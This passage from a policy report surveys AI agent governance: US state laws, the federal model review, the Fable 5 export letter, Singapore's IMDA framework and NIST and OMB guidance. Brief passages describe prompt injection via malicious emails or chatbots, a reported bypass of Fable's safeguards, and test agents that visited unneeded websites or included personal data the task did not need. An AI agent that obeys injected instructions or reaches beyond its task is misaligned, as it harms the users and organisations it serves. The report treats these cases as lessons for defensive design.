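The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act covers many more companies than SB 53 but prohibits much less. It mainly bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to do certain harmful things, such as encourage self-harm or crime, or discriminate unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and must first give the company 60 days to correct the violation.

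The Act also contains a defence under which a company is not liable if it both discovers its violation through an internal review process and substantially complies with the generative AI profile of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, or with another recognised framework for managing AI risk. Other routes to the defence do not require following a framework, such as discovering the violation through adversarial testing or a complaint. ISO/IEC 42001 could plausibly count as another recognised framework, though the Act does not name it.

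This defence is of limited use to most companies with agents. Unlike Ohio's cybersecurity defence, it applies only to the attorney general's cases under the Act, not to customers' lawsuits. A shop that carelessly let its agent overcharge Texans could not use the defence if those customers sued. It would also hardly need the defence against the attorney general, because carelessness alone does not violate the Act's bans, which require bad intent.

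California's AB 316 added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. In private lawsuits, the section bars defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. This matters for agents because their makers advertise them as autonomous, and a company might otherwise try to blame a program that nobody can sue.

If a California shop's AI agent sends a customer's $300 refund to a stranger, the shop can't defend itself by arguing that the agent chose the account on its own. The customer still has to prove that the shop is legally responsible, for example because it was negligent. The shop can still argue that something else caused the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the customer or the agent's vendor was partly at fault.

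The forbidden defense, that the agent acted by itself, is similar to the permitted one, that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, and courts will have to distinguish them. The shop's records would probably matter a great deal. A log showing that a gateway had checked the account number would support the shop. A Policy Card containing a rule that the shop never installed would help the customer. In *Elledge*, the school district's use of safety standards for its new equipment counted against it in a similar way.

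### Colorado and the attempts to override state law

SB 53 regulates the companies that build the largest models, whatever their customers do with them. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 regulated systems according to their use. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* contrasts the two approaches and notes that Colorado's covered both the development and deployment of high-risk systems. These were systems that make, or help make, important decisions in areas such as jobs, loans and housing. An agent that screened job applicants would have been an obvious example, even if it ran on a small model.

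The Act named ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework. A company that followed either, and that found and corrected its own violation, would have had a defence. But the legislature postponed the Act from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law on automated decisions, due to start in January 2027.

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state statute. The agencies can sue or attach conditions to federal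 money, but only Congress, or a court applying federal law, can override a state law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

OpenAI has proposed a compromise that the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes as "reverse federalism". Congress would write the substance of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 into federal law, then bar the states from regulating the same matters. Federal law would still require developers to follow their own frameworks, but New York could no longer use its rulemaking power to go further. California would not have to repeal anything, because SB 53 already provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Congress does not appear to have passed this plan or any other general override by December 2026.

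### The voluntary federal review

Federal policy on testing models before release has been harder to categorize. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which set up a review of models that might be dangerous in cyberattacks. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyberattack abilities and a threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet the threshold.

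The agencies also had to design a "voluntary framework" under which a developer could:

1. ask the government whether a model it is developing meets the threshold
2. give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive it
3. work with the government to choose those partners, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order also states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new models. It mentions AI agents only once, where it directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use them to break into computers. The review covers a model's abilities but not the tools and permissions that a company later gives an agent.

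The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not require licensing and that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out, however, that a compulsory system would also need a government test for dangerous models. A later Congress or president could make the review mandatory without having to develop the test.

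By early August the White House said it had finished the framework, but Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that it would not disclose the contents or who had seen them. A column in the Japanese trade publication クラウド Watch, *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026), reported that the review excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, that the framework was still unpublished. It was unclear which models it covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

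### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that barred all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff, from using the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

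The letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that a particular export now needs a licence. Such letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the department had used them to block sales of advanced chips to China, but that nobody had previously enforced export controls against access to an AI model.

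The two sides disagreed about the reason. In Rozenshtein's summary, David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner (reportedly Amazon) had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export law only after Anthropic refused. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It added that the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

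The letter's legality is doubtful. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who types a question into Fable receives only an answer, not the model's code or its weights (the numbers that make it work). The export regulator has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, even though the letter applied to foreigners from every country.

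The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy many of a model's abilities by training its own model on a very large number of that model's answers, a process called distillation. The Harvard essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software, where the rules on foreigners inside the United States exclude the version of a program that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it.

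Rozenshtein thought the legal basis was plausible, mainly because some of a model's answers could count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a hacking tool. But he noted that this would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's safeguards did not work, which was the point in dispute. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, and it would have had little reason to do so if existing law were clear.

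A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the letter in court on 23 June. The Commerce Department then issued a second letter, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, that allowed listed organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Willison (2026) reproduces Anthropic's 30 June notice announcing that the department had lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic began to restore access the next day.

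The episode showed that companies using agents face a risk that none of the certificates in the previous section covers. If the vendor had built the refund agent on Fable 5, the agent would have stopped working that evening through no fault of the vendor or the shop. The vendor could have switched to an older model, but the agent's latest test results would no longer have applied.

### Whether federal review is a mandate

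OpenAI had planned a general release of its GPT-5.6 models, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it started with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the partners as organisations the government had vetted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the change "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

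The five tests from the beginning of this report give different answers for the framework, the letter and the request.

| | The framework in the June order | The letter to Anthropic | The request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issued it | Federal agencies, on the president's instructions | The Commerce Department | The US government |
| Whom it binds | No developer | Anthropic | Nobody, formally |
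| What triggers the duty | Nothing, since developers choose whether to take part | Giving a foreign national access without a licence | Nothing in any published rule |
| Who checks | The NSA decides which models qualify | The Commerce Department | Officials, who knew which partners had access |
| What follows a breach | No penalty in the order | Civil or criminal penalties | No stated penalty |

Adam Conner, who wrote the Lawfare article, had already argued that this was a mandate in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He concedes that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps together did. The sequence of events supports this. If Sacks's account is right, Anthropic refused a request and received a legal order. Two weeks later, OpenAI received a request and complied. The law firm Spencer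 Fane similarly argues in *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* that criminal penalties under export law made the voluntary framework coercive in practice. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst kind of licensing because the decision came after the release and followed no agreed threshold.

The first argument against reading the order as a licensing system is its own disclaimer. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a system this way, because the order relies on no statute that would permit one, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. The framework was also unfinished in June, as the agencies had until 1 August to design it. This weakens the claim in Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the government used the "voluntary" system to shape the release of two powerful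 models within weeks. The letter to Anthropic rested on export law, which existed before the order and would remain if the president revoked the order.

Third Way's *Check Before Launch* makes the opposite complaint, that the review is too weak. It calls for compulsory vetting because developers can withdraw from voluntary tests at any time. It adds that NIST's centre for testing AI models, with a budget of $15 million, can't assess them reliably. It would be odd to call a voluntary review a licence, though Anthropic's experience gives developers a strong reason to stay in it.

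The letter to Anthropic was a legal mandate while it lasted, unless a court finds that the Commerce Department exceeded its powers. The framework, on its published terms, is not a legal mandate. OpenAI had no legal duty to agree to the government's request, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that refused. "De facto licensing" seems a fair description of the government's conduct in June and July 2026. It is too early to describe the framework itself that way, because the evidence concerns two companies in the weeks before the framework was ready, and the framework's final terms are secret.

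The legal label matters because Anthropic could have asked a court to review the letter, whereas OpenAI had agreed to a request and had little to challenge. Developers also can't rely on the voluntary review for protection. The June order doesn't give developers that submit a model a defence like those in Ohio and Texas, and Anthropic had to withdraw both models even though it had worked with the government on testing before the launch.

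Even Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute with a fair and transparent process. Rozenshtein and Conner also want Congress to set the rules. Conner's proposals include public disclosure of any restriction, access to the courts and a possible congressional override. Conner describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts. Such a law would give the government more explicit power over models than the June order does, but developers would know what could trigger a restriction and how to contest it.

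## January to October 2026: voluntary government guidance on agents

The June order was about models and left companies to decide how to run the agents they build on those models. NIST and Singapore's telecoms and media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), have written advice on running agents. A company can legally ignore the advice, but it may have trouble explaining that decision to a customer or a court.

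NIST's earlier guidance, the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, is voluntary and meant for any organisation that develops or uses AI. It has four functions: *govern* (setting policies and deciding who is responsible), *map* (working out what a system is for and whom it could harm), *measure* (testing and monitoring) and *manage* (responding to the risks found). The online shop could apply all four to its refund agent, but the framework contains little about restricting an agent's tools because NIST wrote it before many companies had agents.

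NIST can't penalise anyone for ignoring the framework, but a Texas law gives it some legal weight by offering a defence to companies that follow its generative AI profile. Singapore's newer framework has no similar law supporting it, though its advice on agents is much more specific.

### Singapore's four dimensions

Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, announced the framework in Davos on 22 January 2026. MDDI's launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), called it the first in the world with a comprehensive guide for businesses that deploy agents. After feedback from more than 60 companies, IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May and updated it on 5 June.

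IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) covers agents that an organisation builds itself or gets from a vendor. It groups its advice into four "dimensions".

| Dimension | What IMDA recommends | What the shop could do |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and bound the risks upfront | Choose suitable tasks, and limit the agent's tools, data and autonomy | Let the agent refund orders but not change prices |
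| Make humans meaningfully accountable | Assign responsibilities and decide which actions need approval | Have a manager approve refunds above €100 |
| Implement technical controls and processes | Build in safeguards, test before release, monitor afterwards | Try to trick the agent into overpaying |
| Enable end-user responsibility | Tell users what the agent does, and train staff who work with it | Tell customers that they are talking to an agent, and whom to contact if it makes a mistake |

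### Limits and identity

IMDA's guidance starts with whether a task suits an agent, which depends on how bad a mistake would be and how likely it is. A mistake is worse if the agent handles sensitive data or takes irreversible actions. It is more likely if the task is complicated, or if the agent reads material from the open web or plans its own steps instead of following a fixed procedure.

The software company Dayos used a similar method when it replaced its help-desk software with an agent. It scored each type of request by how serious a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles password resets and other simple requests without an engineer. These make up 60% of requests, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample of them. For another 30%, such as repairing a failed connection between two systems, the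 agent proposes a solution and an engineer must approve it. The remaining 10% includes security changes, which Dayos does not let the agent make.

IMDA recommends building limits into the software around the agent rather than relying on instructions to the agent. If the shop doesn't want its agent to change delivery addresses, it should block the agent from using the tool that changes them, since a malicious email could override an instruction not to use it. Where a hard limit is impossible, IMDA suggests more monitoring or human review.

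Agents from outside vendors are harder to limit because the customer can't see everything they do. MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, confines the agents in a vendor's product to that product by default. The vendor will have tested its agents there, but perhaps not on MSD's other systems.

IMDA also recommends giving each agent its own identity, which other systems can verify cryptographically. The organisation should issue all identities from a central system, link each one to a user, a department or a supervising agent, and record whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular person. This would give the managers in Elsayed and Jones's interviews much of the inventory they wanted.

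An agent's permissions should cover only its task, expire after a set time or session, and not be transferable. As a rule of thumb, users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. This rule does not fully solve the problem of the healthcare employee who shares an agent with a colleague who has less access, because the system must also check the rights of whoever is asking. IMDA acknowledges that current systems have difficulty when one agent serves several people with different permissions.

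City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, had the consultancy Knovel test its agents for this kind of leak. Testers logged in to accounts with restricted access and asked increasingly indirect questions about other parts of the business. For example, a user with access only to property data might ask about a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. The testers then compared the answers with those an authorised user received. IMDA's summary describes the method but not the results.

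### Human approval

IMDA suggests requiring approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and for any others the user chooses. It lists payments as an example of irreversible actions, so a strict reader might conclude that a manager should approve every refund, even one of €10. But elsewhere IMDA describes an agent that needs approval only for payments above a set amount, which would fit the shop's €100 limit. Because the guidance is voluntary, the shop can choose the reading that suits its risks and record its reasons, whereas the same ambiguity in a statute could decide a lawsuit.

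People who approve many requests may stop reading them, a problem that Feng and colleagues raised but did not solve. Version 1.5 suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how long they take to decide. These numbers are hard to interpret without a comparison. A manager who approves 1,000 refunds in a row may be careless, or the agent may be very good. But if an independent check finds that about 2% of similar requests are wrong, a careful manager should have rejected about 20, so approving all 1,000 suggests carelessness.

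IMDA also recommends keeping requests for approval short and making the risk clear. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files without permission but needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts only for the session. It explains in plain language what a complicated command will do. It may ask again about a type of command the user has already approved if a new version looks suspicious. An approver who can't read the command has to trust the explanation, so IMDA also wants approvers to have enough expertise to judge the agent's work.

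### Testing and later changes

IMDA advises organisations to test an agent before release to see whether it completes its tasks, follows policy, uses the right tools correctly and copes with errors. It recommends examining each step as well as the final result, and repeating tests because an agent may act differently when given the same request. Agents that work together also need joint tests. In one of IMDA's examples, a customer-support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks the larger refunds.

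Google and three Singapore government agencies tested agents that operate a computer much as a person does. One task was to help citizens apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, the agent included personal details the application did not need. Its logged reasoning showed that it sometimes considered the details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to include everything it had. A test that checked only whether the agent completed the form would have missed the problem. The testers also had a malicious chatbot give the agent instructions, and in some cases the agent visited websites it had no reason to visit.

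IMDA recommends introducing agents gradually because tests can't anticipate everything. In October 2025 GovTech, the government's technology agency, gave its own staff two coding agents. It did not let the agents connect to outside tools through MCP or work on critical infrastructure. GovTech used this first phase to prepare central logging and a list of approved connections. By the time of version 1.5, it was beginning to extend the programme to other agencies.

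Version 1.5 added advice on reviewing changes. A small edit to an agent's instructions may need only a light review, while a new model may need a full one. In the earlier example, the refund agent's vendor switched models ten days after AIUC's test. A vendor that followed IMDA's advice would review the new model when it switched, instead of waiting for the next quarterly test.

The new version also covers risks from groups of agents and the possibility that staff will forget how to do work they have handed over to agents. Most of its additions are practical, and the case studies show how companies have applied similar ideas. The case studies are weaker evidence that the framework reduces harm, because the companies supplied them and few report how often their agents failed. Dayos, for instance, reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but not how many requests its agent handled wrongly.

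### What the framework does without legal force

IMDA mostly writes that organisations "should consider" its recommendations, and sets no penalty for those that don't. It also writes that "the organisations that deploy agents and the humans who oversee them remain accountable", but any legal liability has to come from other law.

According to The Business Times' *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents*, Teo said it was "too early" to determine how to assign liability for the agent itself, but that consumer protection laws still applied. In a reply about language models more generally, the ministry said courts could also apply contract law and tort law, which covers negligence (MDDI, 2026). A customer who loses money because of the shop's agent could therefore sue, even though the framework gives customers no right to compensation.

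The Personal Data Protection Act is another example. MDDI (2025) named it among the laws that already cover many AI risks. IMDA acts as the Personal Data Protection Commission, which enforces the Act. The Act requires organisations to make reasonable security arrangements for personal data. If an agent leaked customer records, the commission could ask whether the company's arrangements were reasonable, and IMDA's advice on limiting access would be an obvious comparison. The company would not be liable merely for departing from that advice, but it would need a good explanation.

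Some members of parliament have asked whether the government will go further. In May, Sylvia Lim asked what would turn the framework from a "voluntary code" into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) replied that the framework set out guidance and that the government would keep monitoring how companies used agents, but did not say what would lead to enforceable standards.

In July MDDI (2026) said the need for regulation depended on the possible harm and on whether existing measures were effective. It also said that guidelines for particular sectors "may not be for compliance at the outset" but gave regulators useful feedback for future policies. When another member asked in August about mandatory rules for high-consequence uses of agents, MDDI (2026) referred to its July answer. Guidance can therefore help regulators test an approach before making it mandatory, though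 the ministry has not promised that regulation will follow.

Companies have some reason to pay attention in the meantime. Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* recommends that companies compare their agents with the framework and fix any gaps. The law firm Baker McKenzie gave similar advice after the May update. A buyer could also copy parts of the framework into a contract.

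### How guidance gets misreported as law

The framework is voluntary, though some accounts make it sound compulsory. Kroehl writes that the January version "requires each agent to carry a verifiable digital identity" and an audit trail showing who authorised what, but the text of that version differs from this description.

| Kroehl's account | January 2026 text | May 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| The framework "requires" these things | Organisations "should consider" them as best practices | The same |
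| Each agent has a verifiable digital identity | An agent "should have its own unique identity" | The identity should be unique and "cryptographically verifiable" |
| An audit trail shows who authorised the agent | Organisations should clearly record delegations of authority | The same, with more detailed advice on logs |

Kroehl is roughly right about the records but wrong about their legal force. The word "verifiable" is also missing from IMDA's January identity advice. Kroehl's paper is dated 14 June, after version 1.5 came out, so Kroehl may have combined the date of one version with the text of the other. Kroehl's company runs a credential system for agents and could benefit if customers believed such credentials were compulsory, but the mistake may well be innocent.

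Less obvious wording can also make voluntary guidance sound mandatory. JD Supra's *Singapore's New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (2026)* (2026) says organisations "must" evaluate certain risks, although it also calls the framework nonbinding. Even the ministry's launch statement refers to measures that organisations "need to put in place to deploy agents responsibly". Quoting only "need to put in place" could make these measures seem legally required, when the statement presents them as conditions for responsible deployment.

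Such mistakes can cost money. A company might buy credentials for every agent because it wrongly fears a fine, or a vendor might advertise that its product meets a legal requirement that does not exist. Readers can catch these mistakes by asking who checks compliance and what happens after a breach. Unless another law or a contract applies, nobody checks compliance with IMDA's framework, and a breach has no consequences.

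### NIST's work on agent identity

In February 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. The centre is now called CAISSI because an executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". NIST has left its older documents unchanged, so both sets of names remain in use.

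The initiative's three strands are industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on security and identity, according to Paktiti's *Everything you should know about NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*. The blogger shiwani42 reported in *Who Is That Agent?* that CAISI also planned April meetings on barriers to AI adoption in healthcare, finance and education.

The most detailed early document on identity came from another part of NIST, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from commercially available products. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper, proposed a project to adapt existing identity standards to agents and listed several candidates. The uses in the last column are illustrations.

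| Candidate | What it does | How the shop could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Connects agents to tools and data | Connect the agent to the order database |
| OAuth 2.0/2.1 | Grants limited access through tokens | Let the agent issue refunds but not change prices |
| OpenID Connect | Confirms a user's identity | Confirm which manager approved a refund |
| SPIFFE/SPIRE | Gives running programs cryptographic identities | Distinguish the agent from other software |
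| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes accounts across systems | Close the agent's accounts when the shop retires it |
| Next Generation Access Control | Sets detailed access rules that can change after an event | Suspend refunds after a suspicious series of requests |

Much of the paper consists of questions these standards do not settle. One is how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. Another is what should happen when an agent combines data from several sources. An employee may be allowed to see a list of staff, a holiday calendar and a seating plan, but a table combining them could show a thief which offices are empty.

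The project would begin with agents inside organisations, which can control both the agent and the systems it uses. It would not initially cover outside agents from untrusted sources. South and colleagues' delegation tokens would be useful for Ana's travel agent, but the project would probably not cover that kind of agent until a later phase.

The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to its co-author Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. Two industry coalitions asked for lasting logs that clearly separate what a person intended from what the agent did (Kotz, *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*). In response to CAISI's separate request for comments on agent security, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, warned that identity systems do not yet provide control as detailed as people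 and agents expect.

NIST followed up with a series of blog posts. In the first, published in August, it drew on the comments to warn against sharing login credentials with agents. If the refund agent used a manager's password, the log would record its actions as the manager's. In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, a subject the concept paper had listed as relevant. The second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October and covered the design of systems that manage agents' identities.

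None of these documents creates a legal duty. The intended product is a voluntary practice guide with detailed examples that companies could copy.

### Control overlays for one agent or several

NIST is also planning security guidance for agents in the form of *overlays* to SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security and privacy controls. An overlay selects the controls that matter for one kind of system and explains how to apply them. Federal agencies already have to use the catalogue for their own systems, but private companies generally don't unless a contract requires it. The overlays could therefore affect agencies and their suppliers more than a blog post would.

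The controls in the following table are already in the catalogue. The examples show how an overlay might adapt them and are not NIST's text.

| Existing control | With one refund agent | With several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (AC-6) | The agent can read orders and issue refunds, but nothing else | The agent that reads customers' emails can't issue refunds itself |
| Information flow enforcement (AC-4) | The agent can't send customer data outside the shop | An agent can't pass customer data to another agent that doesn't need it |
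| Service identification and authentication (IA-9) | The agent proves its identity to the payment system | The agents also prove their identities to one another |
| Event logging (AU-2) | The log records each refund and the rule that allowed it | The log also records which agent requested it from which |

A system with several agents needs controls beyond those used for each agent alone. Suppose a malicious email causes the email-reading agent to request a €90 refund. The payment agent may correctly verify the sender of the request and still pay, because the amount is within the limit. To prevent this, the payment agent or a gateway would also have to check the order independently.

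NIST had not published drafts of its agent overlays by 20 October 2026, when its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed single-agent and multi-agent systems as proposed use cases. It had released a general concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026. A vendor claiming to comply with NIST's agent overlay at that point would have been referring to an unpublished text.

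### Who authorised the action?

Suppose a manager approves a €140 refund for the coat, the refund agent pays the customer, and the shop's accountant later asks who authorised the payment. IMDA advises on what the records should show, while NIST, in its concept paper, mainly asks how to produce reliable ones.

| | IMDA's advice | NIST's concept paper |
|---|---|---|
| Link between agent and person | Link the agent's identity to a user, a department or a supervising agent | Asks how to bind an agent's identity to a human's when a person must approve an action |
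| Acting for someone else | Record whether the agent acted independently or for a named user | Proposes linking users to agents, and asks how to handle delegation |
| Limits of authority | Give the agent no more access than the user who authorises it | Asks how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action |
| Reliability of the record | Keep logs of failures that nobody can delete | Asks how to make logs tamper-proof and trace actions to human authorisation |

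In the coat example, the two approaches complement each other. The shop could follow IMDA's advice by recording the agent, the manager and the approval, and a future NIST guide might show how to protect that record from tampering.

The €80 headphone refund is a harder case because the agent issued it without asking anyone. The compliance officer wrote the rule authorising such refunds but never saw this one. If the log contains only the customer-service department's name, the accountant won't know who set the limit. A better log would include the version of the rule and the name of the person who approved it.

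One of IMDA's case studies comes close to this solution. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential stating which employee records the agent may use and how much it may pay in total. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits and keeps a record that is difficult to alter. The company can trace each payment to the director's authorisation even if the director did not approve it individually.

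Like Ana's delegation token, the credential could show whether a payment was within the agent's authority, but it would not settle who bears the loss if the director set the maximum too high and the agent overpaid someone.

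## 2025 to 2026: what public and private buyers require of agents

Companies can ignore advice from NIST or IMDA, but a buyer can make a voluntary tool binding on a seller by requiring it in a contract, without waiting for legislation.

Suppose a federal agency that lends money to farmers wants to buy an AI agent that would read loan applications, ask for missing documents and recommend decisions. The agency could control the agent at five points in the purchase.

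| Part of the purchase | What the agency does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bid condition | Rejects bids that lack something it asked for | Vendors must hold an AIUC-1 certificate |
| Contract clause | Turns the condition into a lasting promise | The vendor must keep the certificate until the contract ends |
| Evidence | Asks for proof during the contract | The vendor sends the results of each quarterly test |
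| Audit right | Checks for itself | Agency staff inspect the logs and run their own tests |
| Remedy | Responds to a breach | The agency ends the contract or claims damages |

Leaving out one of these requirements can make the others ineffective. If the agency asks for the certificate only in the bid, the vendor could let it lapse soon after signing without breaking the contract. Without an audit right, the agency mostly has to rely on the vendor's account of what the AI agent did.

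A vendor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment to the federal government can lose the contract and, under the False Claims Act, owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. The Act does not penalize honest mistakes. A whistleblower can bring the case and keep part of the money. For example, a vendor might bill an agency for a service in which a loan officer reviews every rejection, knowing that the agent sends rejections by itself. The government would have to show that the lie was material, meaning that it mattered to the decision to pay.

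These remedies mainly protect the agency. A farmer whom the agent wrongly rejects usually can't sue the vendor for breaking the contract, because the farmer is not a party to it.

### What the White House requires of agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued two memoranda on AI on 3 April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. The White House (2025) presented them as a way to cut bureaucracy that had slowed the adoption of AI. They bind agencies, so a requirement applies to a vendor only if an agency writes it into a contract.

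The strictest rules in M-25-21 apply to "high-impact" AI. OMB defines this as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on matters such as people's rights, their safety or their access to credit. OMB presumes that certain listed uses are high-impact, including decisions on federal loans. A use can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision, so the farm agency could not avoid the rules just by having a loan officer approve what the agent recommends.

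Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI.

| Practice | What it could mean for the loan agent |
|---|---|
| Test before deployment | Run past applications through the agent and compare its recommendations with the right decisions |
| Assess the impact | Describe the benefits, the data and the risks to applicants, and have someone who did not help develop the agent review the assessment |
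| Monitor continuously | Look for changes in the agent's decisions after the vendor updates it |
| Train staff | Teach loan officers when to doubt a recommendation |
| Provide human oversight | Make sure that someone can step in, and add a fail-safe where practicable |
| Offer a remedy | Let a rejected farmer ask a person to review the decision |
| Take feedback | Give applicants and loan officers a way to report problems |

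Agencies often can't see inside a vendor's model. In that case, OMB allows them to test the service by sending it questions and studying the answers, or to give the vendor test data and obtain the results.

If the agency does not follow the practices, it must safely stop using the AI. But its chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase risks overall or get in the way of critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary. Small, short pilots are also exempt if the officer approves them.

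An agency can also decide that a use is not high-impact. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes screening people before federal employment. Yet the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, told agencies in August 2026 that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The two positions are formally compatible, because OMB's presumption covers only AI that is a principal basis for the decision. But if a recruiter with 2,000 applications reads only the 50 that the AI ranks highest, the AI has effectively rejected the other 1,950, even if the agency describes its role as support.

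### What OMB's terms add to a contract

OMB's memorandum *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) applies to contracts that agencies put out to bid from 30 September 2025, and to older contracts that they renew or extend after that date. Agencies must include some of its terms where they apply, while others are only suggestions.

| Agencies must include | OMB encourages agencies to include or consider |
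|---|---|
| The right to monitor and evaluate the AI regularly, for example every quarter | A duty on the vendor to monitor the AI and correct unacceptable behaviour |
| The access and time they need for independent tests, unless they let the vendor do the testing | Performance standards that a new version must meet before the vendor deploys it |
| Compliance with the minimum practices for high-impact AI | A duty to go back to the old version if the new one falls short |
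| A ban on training commercial AI with non-public government data unless the agency agrees | Notice before the vendor adds new AI features |
| Protection against becoming dependent on one vendor | Payments that depend on performance |

An agency that runs its own tests must use data it has chosen, and the vendor should not be able to see that data, so that it cannot prepare the agent for the exact test cases. If the vendor runs the tests, the agency must ask for results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, where practicable. These rights are stronger than those a buyer gets from a certificate alone.

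The terms that would help most when a vendor changes the model behind an agent are only suggested. An agency that includes only the compulsory terms might not discover a bad update until its next quarterly evaluation, after the agent has handled thousands of applications.

M-25-22 also does not apply to intelligence agencies, national security systems, or AI that a contractor happens to use while doing other work. It excludes common commercial products with AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text, but OMB thinks it probably applies if people buy the word processor mainly for its AI. Vendors have been adding agents to ordinary office software, so agencies may have to reconsider a product they already own when its AI becomes the main reason for using it.

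### What FedRAMP authorisation covers

Before an agency can use an AI system that runs as a federal information system, one of its officials must formally accept the security risk by granting an "authorization to operate". For cloud services, the official can draw on FedRAMP, a government programme that assesses a service's security once so that many agencies can reuse the result. Most agents that an agency might rent run in a vendor's cloud, so FedRAMP affects which ones can enter the federal market.

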